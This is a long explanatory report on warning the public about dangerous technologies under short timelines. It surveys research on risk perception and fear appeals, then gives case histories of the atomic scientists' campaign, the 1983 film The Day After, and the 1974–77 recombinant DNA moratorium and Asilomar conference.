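# Warning the public about dangerous technologies when time seems short: AI compared with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and the year 2000 problem

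## What risk communication is, and what a short time horizon adds

Risk communication means telling people about a possible harm, how likely it is and what they can do about it, and listening to their responses. Most of it concerns familiar dangers, as when a doctor explains a drug's side effects or a city warns residents about floods. A smaller part concerns new technologies. Since 1945, scientists and engineers have publicly warned about nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, climate change, faulty dates in computers and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

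Some of these warnings are about harm that could be extreme, up to the death of nearly everyone, and could come within a few years. That combination is unusual. Climate scientists mostly describe damage that builds over decades, and they can point to warming that thermometers already record. Someone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe before 2030 has no such record and little time to assemble one. Psychologists know a fair amount about how people respond to warnings, but much less about how a near date changes that response.

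### What the communicator is trying to do

The US National Academy of Sciences defined risk communication as a two-way exchange of information and opinion, according to *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the older view, an expert passed facts to an audience. The review lists four functions of the exchange: helping people understand a risk, getting them to change what they do about it, building trust in the institutions that manage it, and giving them a part in the decisions.

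These aims can conflict. A campaigner who wants people to act has a reason to leave out doubts that people need to hear in order to understand the risk. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) separates informing people from influencing them. The sociologist Ortwin Renn (1989) argued in *Risk analysis* that good communication gives people the tools to join a debate about risk, and does not include luring them into accepting something they fear.

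The National Research Council also distinguishes personal action from public debate, which matters a good deal for extreme technologies. A smoker can respond to a warning by quitting, but nobody can opt out of a nuclear war, so a warning about one has to work through voters, officials and governments. The people in that debate may disagree about values and whom to trust as much as about the facts, and more information settles only the factual disagreements.

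### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge risk by more than the number of deaths, as the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues showed in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They asked four groups to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies, including motorcycles, handguns, X-rays and nuclear power. The groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a community-service club for business people, and experts. Everyone gave the item they thought least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The experts' scores followed the best estimates of yearly deaths very closely, while the lay groups' scores followed them only moderately.

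Nuclear power is the clearest example. The students and the League members ranked it the riskiest of the thirty, the club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The disagreement seems to have been mostly about the worst case. Slovic's team asked people how many deaths they expected in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a government report from that time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the coming year.

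The team also asked people to rate each hazard on nine qualities. People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of all nine, seeing its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They found X-rays, which also involve radiation, more familiar and less dreadful. Ratings of the nine qualities tended to be correlated, and statistical analysis reduced them to two factors, which researchers usually call dread and unfamiliarity. Using ratings of dread and deadliness, plus people's own estimates of deaths, the team could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly.

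When experts and the public disagree about a technology that has not yet killed many people, it is harder to conclude that the experts are right and the public is confused, because the experts have no yearly death count to rely on either. Slovic and colleagues noted that even the death estimates for nuclear power plants came from uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

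### Fear appeals

Many campaigns try to frighten people. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential theory of such messages, the extended parallel process model, partly to explain why they sometimes fail.

A householder might read that radon, a radioactive gas, seeps into cellars and causes lung cancer. Under the model, the householder first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and whether it could happen in this house (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, the householder gives it no more thought. If it seems serious, the householder becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, in this case that a fan under the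 floor would clear the gas. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take that action, in this case by finding and paying someone to fit the fan.

How a householder responds depends on that balance. Frightened householders who believe the fan will work act on the danger by ordering a test. Those who see no way out try to reduce their fear instead, by putting the leaflet in a drawer or deciding that the scientists exaggerate. ORAU's short summary of the theory, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, therefore cautions that a frightening health message can backfire if it does not explain how to reduce the risk.

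Experiments only partly support that caution. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. It includes 127 of the 430 reports screened, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour afterwards.

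The pooled effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. An effect of 0.29 is real but modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would be closer to its recommendation about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, and some kinds of message did better than others:

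| Kind of message | Average effect (d) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Has no such statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Concerns health | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 202 |
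| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had roughly double the effect of those without one, which still worked a little on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05).

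Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) read the evidence differently. In *Threatening communication*, they included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), which is much closer to Witte's theory. Six studies is little evidence, but the stricter test is fair because people don't always do what they intend to.

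A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), compared the effects of telling people that a recommended action works and telling them that they can carry it out. It pooled 158 comparisons and excluded measures of attitudes. Messages that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people they could carry it out made no detectable difference. But the two kinds of reassurance usually come in the same message, and only one experiment varied them separately, so the finding is less secure than the number of comparisons suggests.

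A larger difficulty in applying these findings to nuclear weapons or AI is that about four-fifths of the samples in the 2015 analysis concern health, mostly things a person can do alone, such as flossing, getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. The evidence on environmental and social threats is sparse and inconsistent. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated the effect for these threats at 0.24, while Bigsby and Albarracín, with 11 comparisons, estimated it at 0.06. Part of the gap may be because Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes, which tend to change more easily than behavior.

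One experiment in the 2015 collection, which Powell published in 1965, did compare threats at different scales. A threat to the listener's family shifted attitudes strongly in the intended direction (d = 0.84), a threat to the listener shifted them in the opposite direction (−0.52), and a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). Each comparison included fewer than thirty men, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

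When a threat affects a whole society, the recommended action is usually political, such as signing a petition, writing to a legislator or voting. To think the action will work, readers must believe that a government or company will change course, and self-efficacy requires them to believe that one more letter will make a difference. It is harder for a writer to instill these beliefs than to give readers the phone number of a clinic.

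### Distance, salience and false alarms

Psychological distance is how far away something feels in time, place, likelihood or social closeness. The idea is part of construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. They argue that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. For example, people would picture sandbags and a wet carpet if a flood were due next week, but think of a flood in 2080 as "climate impacts". Communicators have predicted from this that a nearer threat will move people more.

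Work on emotion makes the prediction plausible. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the immediate fear or dread that a risk causes from the emotions a person expects to have later. If a near date causes more immediate fear, it should have more force. But Witte's model gives a reason for doubt, because a closer date makes the threat feel more personal and also leaves less time for any remedy to work. Someone who hears that disaster is two years off may reasonably ask what anyone could do by then, and turn to managing their fear. Theory alone can't show which effect is stronger, and researchers have since run a survey experiment that varied the date given for the arrival of advanced AI.

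A warning can also move people in two different ways, by changing their opinion of an issue or by changing its salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with everything else on their minds. Pollsters measure opinion by asking whether respondents support a policy, and salience by asking, for example, what they consider the country's most important problem. If 70 percent of voters favour strict limits on a technology but 1 percent name it as the most important problem, a politician could ignore that majority with little political risk. A warning can therefore persuade most people without leading to any action, or raise an issue's salience without changing anyone's view of it.

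The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, occurs when people become less trusting or less responsive after warnings that were not followed by harm. Residents who have twice fled hurricanes that turned out to sea may stay home for the third.

### What changes when the date is near

In forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when a capability or a harm will arrive. The best way to state one is as probabilities for dates, such as a 10 percent chance by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. When a substantial share of the probability falls in the early years, warning the public changes in several ways.

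The most obvious effect of a short time horizon is that it leaves less time to study the problem and respond. Scientists need years to collect evidence and reach a consensus, and governments need more years to build an agency or negotiate a treaty. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate, researchers can study a harm that is twenty years away for fourteen years before talks have to begin. But if the harm is only four years away, talks should have begun two years ago, and people who take the warning seriously have to rely on quicker, cruder measures, such as a temporary halt.

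Someone warning of an unprecedented event also has no past cases to show, whereas a flood forecaster can show photographs of the last flood. This matters because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, one of several habits that *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* lists. The warner has arguments, models, small-scale experiments and perhaps some films that the audience is reluctant to treat as evidence. Warnings about distant events can have the same weakness, but a later date leaves some hope that smaller accidents will provide evidence in time.

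A short time horizon also makes a forecast easier to check, since nearly everyone who hears a forecast for 2028 will live to see whether it was right, while few will for 2100. This usefully penalises careless predictions, but it also penalises careful ones. If warners say that a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening by a certain year, and they are exactly right about the odds, then nine in ten such warnings will be followed by no disaster. The public will have trouble telling these warnings from mistakes, especially if people prevented the disaster by heeding the warning.

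Shortening a forecast makes the problem worse. Audiences tend to ask for exact answers when only uncertain ones exist, and headline writers supply them by turning "a 10 percent chance by 2028" into "by 2028". Deadline framing, which presents a risk as a date by which people must act, is memorable but easy to ridicule once the date has passed. According to the same review, people are more suspicious of an organisation that has been wrong before. A missed deadline looks like an error whatever the original probabilities were.

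This makes it hard to decide when to warn the public. People who warn early have only weak evidence, so they risk their credibility and may prompt costly precautions against something that never happens. Waiting can bring stronger evidence, but by then the technology may be in wide use, and companies and armies may depend on it. When a hazard develops slowly, scientists can begin with quiet warnings and strengthen them as the data improve. A short timeline leaves less time for those stages, and strong evidence may not arrive until the harm does.

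Historical cases can add to what experiments show about how such warnings fare in practice, but the cases are hard to compare without asking the same questions about each. This report asks who gave the warning, what harm they described, what date they gave for it, what they asked people to do, how the public responded, as far as anyone measured it, and what happened afterwards. Response and outcome need separate answers because the few people who decide can be unmoved by a warning that frightens millions, or can act on one that the public never noticed.

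## Warnings of nuclear war: the atomic scientists of 1945 and a television film of 1983

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb were among the first to warn about it. In June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion, seven scientists in Chicago sent the US government a secret report on what would follow if it used the weapon. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the bomb, and had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. People now make the same argument about rivals in AI. Germany had already surrendered when the scientists sent their report.

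Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued in *The Franck Report* (1945) that the United States could not expect to keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, almost certainly had uranium. A bigger American stockpile would give little protection, because an enemy could plant bombs in several cities and set them off together. They estimated that once the United States had revealed the weapon, other nations might need three or four years to overcome its head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

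The Franck Report of June 1945 urged the American government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning, and to show it first to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. This would leave a better chance of agreeing on international control. The only other protection the report identified was to scatter the country's factories and city-dwellers so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. President Truman's advisers reconsidered on 21 June and still saw no alternative to using the bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

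### The public campaign

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more openly. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Its first chairman, William Higinbotham, then opened a larger body, the Federation of American Scientists, to people who had not worked on the bomb. The scientists argued that there was no secret to keep and no defence against the bomb, so countries would have to control atomic energy together.

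In 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback with essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others. It sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). Philip Morrison described what a single bomb would do to New York. According to Time's review of the book, *World War III Preview*, Edward Condon warned that a saboteur could keep the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT under the counter of a sweet shop. Einstein suggested an international army, and Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Chicago report, suggested inspection by an international corps of scientists. None of the contributors foresaw that the world would soon divide into two hostile blocs.

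The Chicago scientists also founded a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to educate the public. In 1947 its cover showed a clock drawn by the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project. The hands were set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for catastrophe. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes this Doomsday Clock as a warning with some hope in it, since people could still stop the hands. The clock conveys urgency without giving a date, so it can never be wrong, but readers cannot learn from it how likely a war is in any given year.

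### The forecast and the Soviet test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The prediction by Franck's group was off by a few weeks. The *Bulletin*'s editor then moved the clock to three minutes to midnight.

Other scientists' forecasts were close too. Time's *Heads Up* quoted a statement that other countries would need two to five years. In *One World or None*, the chemist Irving Langmuir thought the Russians might need only three. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe expected in the same book that almost any industrial nation could start making bombs in about five. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told a Senate committee that the Russians would take 20 to 60 years, Time reported.

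These forecasts were about the ability to build a bomb, and the scientists had just spent several years learning how hard that was. They knew less about what governments would do with that ability. Beard and Bronson cite some estimates that as many as 56 states have at some time been able to start a weapons programme, but only ten have built a bomb.

The scientists had even less basis for predicting the harm. Franck's group thought that an arms race was likely to lead to war, though they gave no date for one. An arms race followed but did not lead to nuclear war, which could mean that they overestimated the danger or that the world was lucky. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 had been 61 percent, but they doubt that anyone will ever know the real odds.

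### The Baruch Plan

Early proposals for international control were fairly detailed. Franck's group had suggested either rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it. The group wanted inspectors on the spot, because no country would stake its existence on trusting another's signature. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department went further and proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant.

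The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations (UN) that June. He added that no country should be able to veto the authority's punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out controls, and it refused to give up its veto. In late December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had still effectively failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

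The talks failed because each government wanted the other to take the first risk. There was still time to agree, as the Soviet test was more than two and a half years away. The prospect of a Soviet bomb so soon may even have made agreement harder. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet government to stop its bomb project while the United States still had the only bombs. If it continued the project, it could expect to end that monopoly in a few years.

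The scientists had more success at home, where they needed only the consent of their own legislators. When Congress took up a bill that would have left the armed forces with much of the control over atomic energy, the scientists demanded longer hearings and appealed to the public, which generally supported them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act Congress passed put a civilian commission in charge.

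### What the public thought in 1946

Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin* on surveys of Americans' views of the atomic bomb, taken in June and August 1946, before and after the United States tested bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Ninety-eight percent of people had heard of the bomb, and nearly everyone thought it terribly destructive. But half said they were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

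Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason for thinking the danger was imaginary, such as that nobody would ever use the bomb. Most said that they could do nothing about it, that they were busy, or that worrying was the government's job. One respondent, who was picking apples for a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to think about it.

The scientists' timeline had reached the public. At least a quarter of respondents had no idea when other countries would have the bomb, but only 2 percent said never and 5 percent said ten years or "a long time". Most of the others expected it fairly soon. But respondents who had heard of the UN overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb. Most of them thought this meant giving away the secret, although they had just told the interviewer that other countries would soon be able to make their own bombs. Repeating the forecast would probably not have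 helped much, because, as Eberhart concluded, people can accept a judgement without letting it affect the rest of their thinking.

### Did fear help the arms race?

The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' campaign helped prepare Americans for the rearmament the scientists had wanted to prevent. In his account, they deliberately frightened people to win support for international control. When international control failed, people were still afraid, and the most obvious protection left was to have more and better bombs than the Soviet Union. Some officials had disliked the approach at the time. In 1947 David Lilienthal, who chaired the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, complained that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would achieve nothing.

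The 1946 surveys give this argument some support. Many people told interviewers that the bomb made peace easier to keep, because no country would dare start a war against the United States. Eberhart suspected that vivid accounts of the bomb's power made people feel safer, a reaction close to the reasoning behind a large arsenal.

But only a quarter of people in the same surveys were worried, which makes fear a weak explanation for rearmament. The Soviet blockade of Berlin, the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Korean War would probably have led to rearmament whatever the scientists had said. Nobody surveyed the same people from 1945 to 1950 to see whether those who were frightened became more supportive of nuclear weapons.

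A later campaign is also evidence against any general rule that fear backfires. From 1954, scientists warned that open-air nuclear tests were spreading radioactive strontium, which accumulated in milk and children's teeth. Boyer's *Fallout* (1998) credits the resulting alarm with a crucial part in winning the 1963 treaty that moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. The harm was already measurable, and governments could remove much of it by stopping one activity. But public involvement with nuclear weapons then sank very low and stayed there until the late 1970s (Boyer, *From Activism to Apathy*, 1984). Both campaigns fit the narrower claim that frightened people support whatever protection seems available.

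### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched, and that 62 percent of households with a television on were tuned in. The film gave no date for a war and recommended no policy. Activists hoped it would convert the public en masse to a "freeze", under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, and they organised viewing parties to recruit supporters. Conservatives feared mass panic, but telephone helplines for distressed viewers stayed largely quiet.

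Dozens of researchers had prepared to measure the film's effect. For *Before and After "The Day After"* (1984), Adams and colleagues telephoned 510 people around the country before the film and 418 after it, all on the evening of the broadcast. Support for a mutual freeze, opposition to one-sided disarmament and beliefs about how likely a nuclear war was did not change. The one significant shift was in President Reagan's favour. The share of people who declined to name either Reagan or the Democrat Walter Mondale as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 to 58 percent. The journal version, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), describes this as people rallying round the flag.

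Because only a few hours separated the two sets of calls, other news had little chance to affect the answers. But calls made that night could record only first reactions. With samples of this size, sampling error could also hide a change of about five percentage points in support for the freeze.

Two other studies waited longer after the film to question people. In *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, Nelson and Slem (1984) gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it, without telling them why. Only the students who watched the film became more anxious and more convinced of the harm a nuclear war would do. The film had no significant effect on attitudes to arms control. Those attitudes depended partly on what students believed about Soviet intentions, which the film did not address.

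Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Afterwards, respondents thought about nuclear war more, thought themselves less likely to survive one and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, which does not fit the theory that people who feel powerless will turn away from a threat. Stating an intention is easy, though, and the survey did not follow people for long enough to show whether they acted on theirs.

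Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film, probably because of the publicity around it. Non-viewers are therefore a poor comparison group, since subtracting their change from the viewers' would remove part of the effect. Some of the publicity came before the first survey, so it may already have influenced the "before" answers. Because people chose whether to watch, viewers may also have differed from non-viewers from the start.

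Given these weaknesses, the agreement between studies is stronger evidence than any single study. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of public responses since 1945. More than a dozen papers on *The Day After*, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country and intervals from minutes to months, found no effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. The issue became more salient, but this faded after several weeks. Opinion also had little room to shift, because 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual nuclear freeze.

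Fiske found much the same gap that the 1946 surveys had. Most people expected to die if a nuclear war came, yet they seldom worried about one and did nothing to prevent it. The few who campaigned against nuclear weapons thought about them often and believed that citizens could make a difference. Surveys cannot show whether that belief led them to campaign or came from campaigning.

Audience surveys could not have detected any effect the film had on President Reagan. He watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film and other events of that autumn led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Those events included a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a first strike. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, because Reagan kept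 insisting on new missiles in Europe and ordered faster research on missile defence. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but by then the Soviet Union also had a new leader, and nobody can say how much of the change was due to the film.

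## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium called by scientists, 1974 to 1977

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists warned about experiments that nobody had yet shown to be dangerous, and asked colleagues around the world to put them off. The atomic scientists had gone public only after their bombs had destroyed two cities. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a line of research or development. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the biologists' moratorium as the first voluntary research moratorium in the history of science. The nearest precedent was in April 1940, when nuclear physicists outside Germany, Italy and Japan agreed to stop publishing certain results in case these helped the enemy build a bomb.

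### Joining DNA from different species

DNA is the molecule that carries an organism's genes, and recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. The joining became easy in 1972, when a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated an enzyme called EcoRI. When EcoRI cuts DNA, it leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other ends cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can use it to cut out a frog gene and cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. Some of the pieces then join to form a plasmid with the frog gene in it. A bacterium containing this plasmid copies the gene every time it divides.

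Recombinant DNA experiments usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object that if the bacteria escaped and settled in someone's gut, they might spread tumour genes from person to person. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the fullest account of these events. Berg asked other scientists what they thought and then postponed the experiment.

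Other researchers worried about bacteria that would resist antibiotics or make toxins, and about new crop diseases. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts eleven hazards under discussion by 1973. Nobody could say how likely any of them was. The worry was more reasonable because many people entering the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs. Researchers also commonly transferred cultures by sucking them up a glass tube, with a plug of cotton between the liquid and their mouths.

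### The request to stop

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer spoke at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting in New Hampshire. He described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Someone in the audience remarked that any DNA could now be combined. On the last morning the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour to discuss the hazards. The people still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, and a slim majority wanted to publish the letter.

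In what appears to be an early draft of their letter, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that some of the hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". A colleague objected that this made the work sound dangerous when nobody could know whether it was. In the final letter, which *Science* printed in September, they wrote only that the molecules might prove hazardous.

The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. Seven scientists met for a day in April 1974, and that July eleven signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The signers included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including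 tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The committee also asked researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider appointing an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile science.

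Scientists observed the voluntary moratorium. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission, found no known violation. One company that sold the enzymes used to cut DNA enclosed a notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the same work.

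The request was easier to follow than most warnings about technology. The field was small, and its leaders knew one another. Most of its money came from the NIH, which could refuse to fund anyone who ignored the rules. The committee had named particular experiments, so researchers could tell whether their plans were affected, and they usually had other work to do. In Witte's model of fear appeals, efficacy was high because a biologist only had to leave an experiment undone. The 2023 request for an AI pause, by contrast, went to companies competing for customers.

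People didn't have to believe a forecast either, because the experiments were already possible. Biologists who later warned about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, were describing something at least a decade away. Like the Doomsday Clock, the committee's letter gave no date for a disaster. The halt was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards or learned to contain them.

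### Asilomar

The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, nearly all of them molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the scientists that if they could not agree, there was no one else to turn to.

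For three days, agreement seemed unlikely. One working group proposed six classes of experiment, with rules for each. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the letter in July, now wanted to end the halt without classifying experiments this way. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

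Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting the safety rules to match. People who disagreed about recombinant DNA in general could then agree about particular experiments. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged scientists to also use bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

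The lawyers may have done as much to produce agreement. On the third evening they explained who might be liable for an accident, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor could end up with final authority over laboratory rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning, seven months into the halt, the meeting voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the full statement.

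In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended starting with strict precautions and changing them as knowledge improved. They still advised against a few experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous germs or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

### Matching containment to hazard

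The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines assigned each permitted type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. The EK levels took their name from *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades.

| Level | What researchers had to do |
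|---|---|
| P1 | Follow standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Take a few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Keep the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings |
| P4 | Use airlocks and protective clothing, and shower on leaving |
| EK1 | Use ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | Use K-12 so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
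| EK3 | Use EK2 bacteria whose safety researchers had checked by feeding them to animals |

The scheme let the authorities treat the hazard as uncertain without banning everything or allowing everything. If new evidence suggested that a type of experiment was safer than people had thought, the NIH could move it down a level. But the guidelines governed only NIH-supported research, and companies did not have to follow them.

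### Cambridge decides for itself

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether recombinant DNA research was safe enough to do in the city, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for it. Two weeks earlier, a local newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, had put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, took up the cause enthusiastically.

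Residents packed City Hall, and high-school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that Mayor Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were not scientists. He also warned that something like "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, Time's *Doomsday* reported. George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize, and his wife, the biologist Ruth Hubbard, sided with him, so the dispute was not simply between town and university.

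In July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months, and the universities complied.

The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. Some people suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted scientists, but the scientists were already quarrelling, and he doubted he could find any without a settled view. He instead named eight residents in a memo for the City of Cambridge (1976). They included a structural engineer, a nun, a public health nurse, a specialist in infectious diseases and a businessman who had been mayor. Their job was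 to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for about four months and ran itself like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile, scientists debated on the radio, set up stalls in the street and showed council representatives round their laboratories. A residents' group argued in a letter to the local paper that a nuclear accident would at least be "swift and merciful", whereas death from DNA research might be slow.

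In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The rules would allow experiments that needed up to P3 and EK2 containment. A five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city. The council adopted nearly all of this in February, and even Vellucci voted for it.

Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, both praised the board, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Because one of them had lost, their praise is good evidence that the process was fair. The board also reached a conclusion close to that of the NIH's experts, which suggests that ordinary citizens can judge a technical risk if they have a hundred hours to spend on it, though few ever do.

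### Congress and the wider public

In March 1977, protesters at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences in Washington sang "We shall not be cloned" and unfurled a banner with a quotation from Hitler, which an angry biologist tore up. Two bills to regulate the research were already before Congress, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Most people thought some law was inevitable, but none passed. A law probably seemed less necessary because the NIH was already regulating most of the research and the evidence of danger grew weaker while Congress debated.

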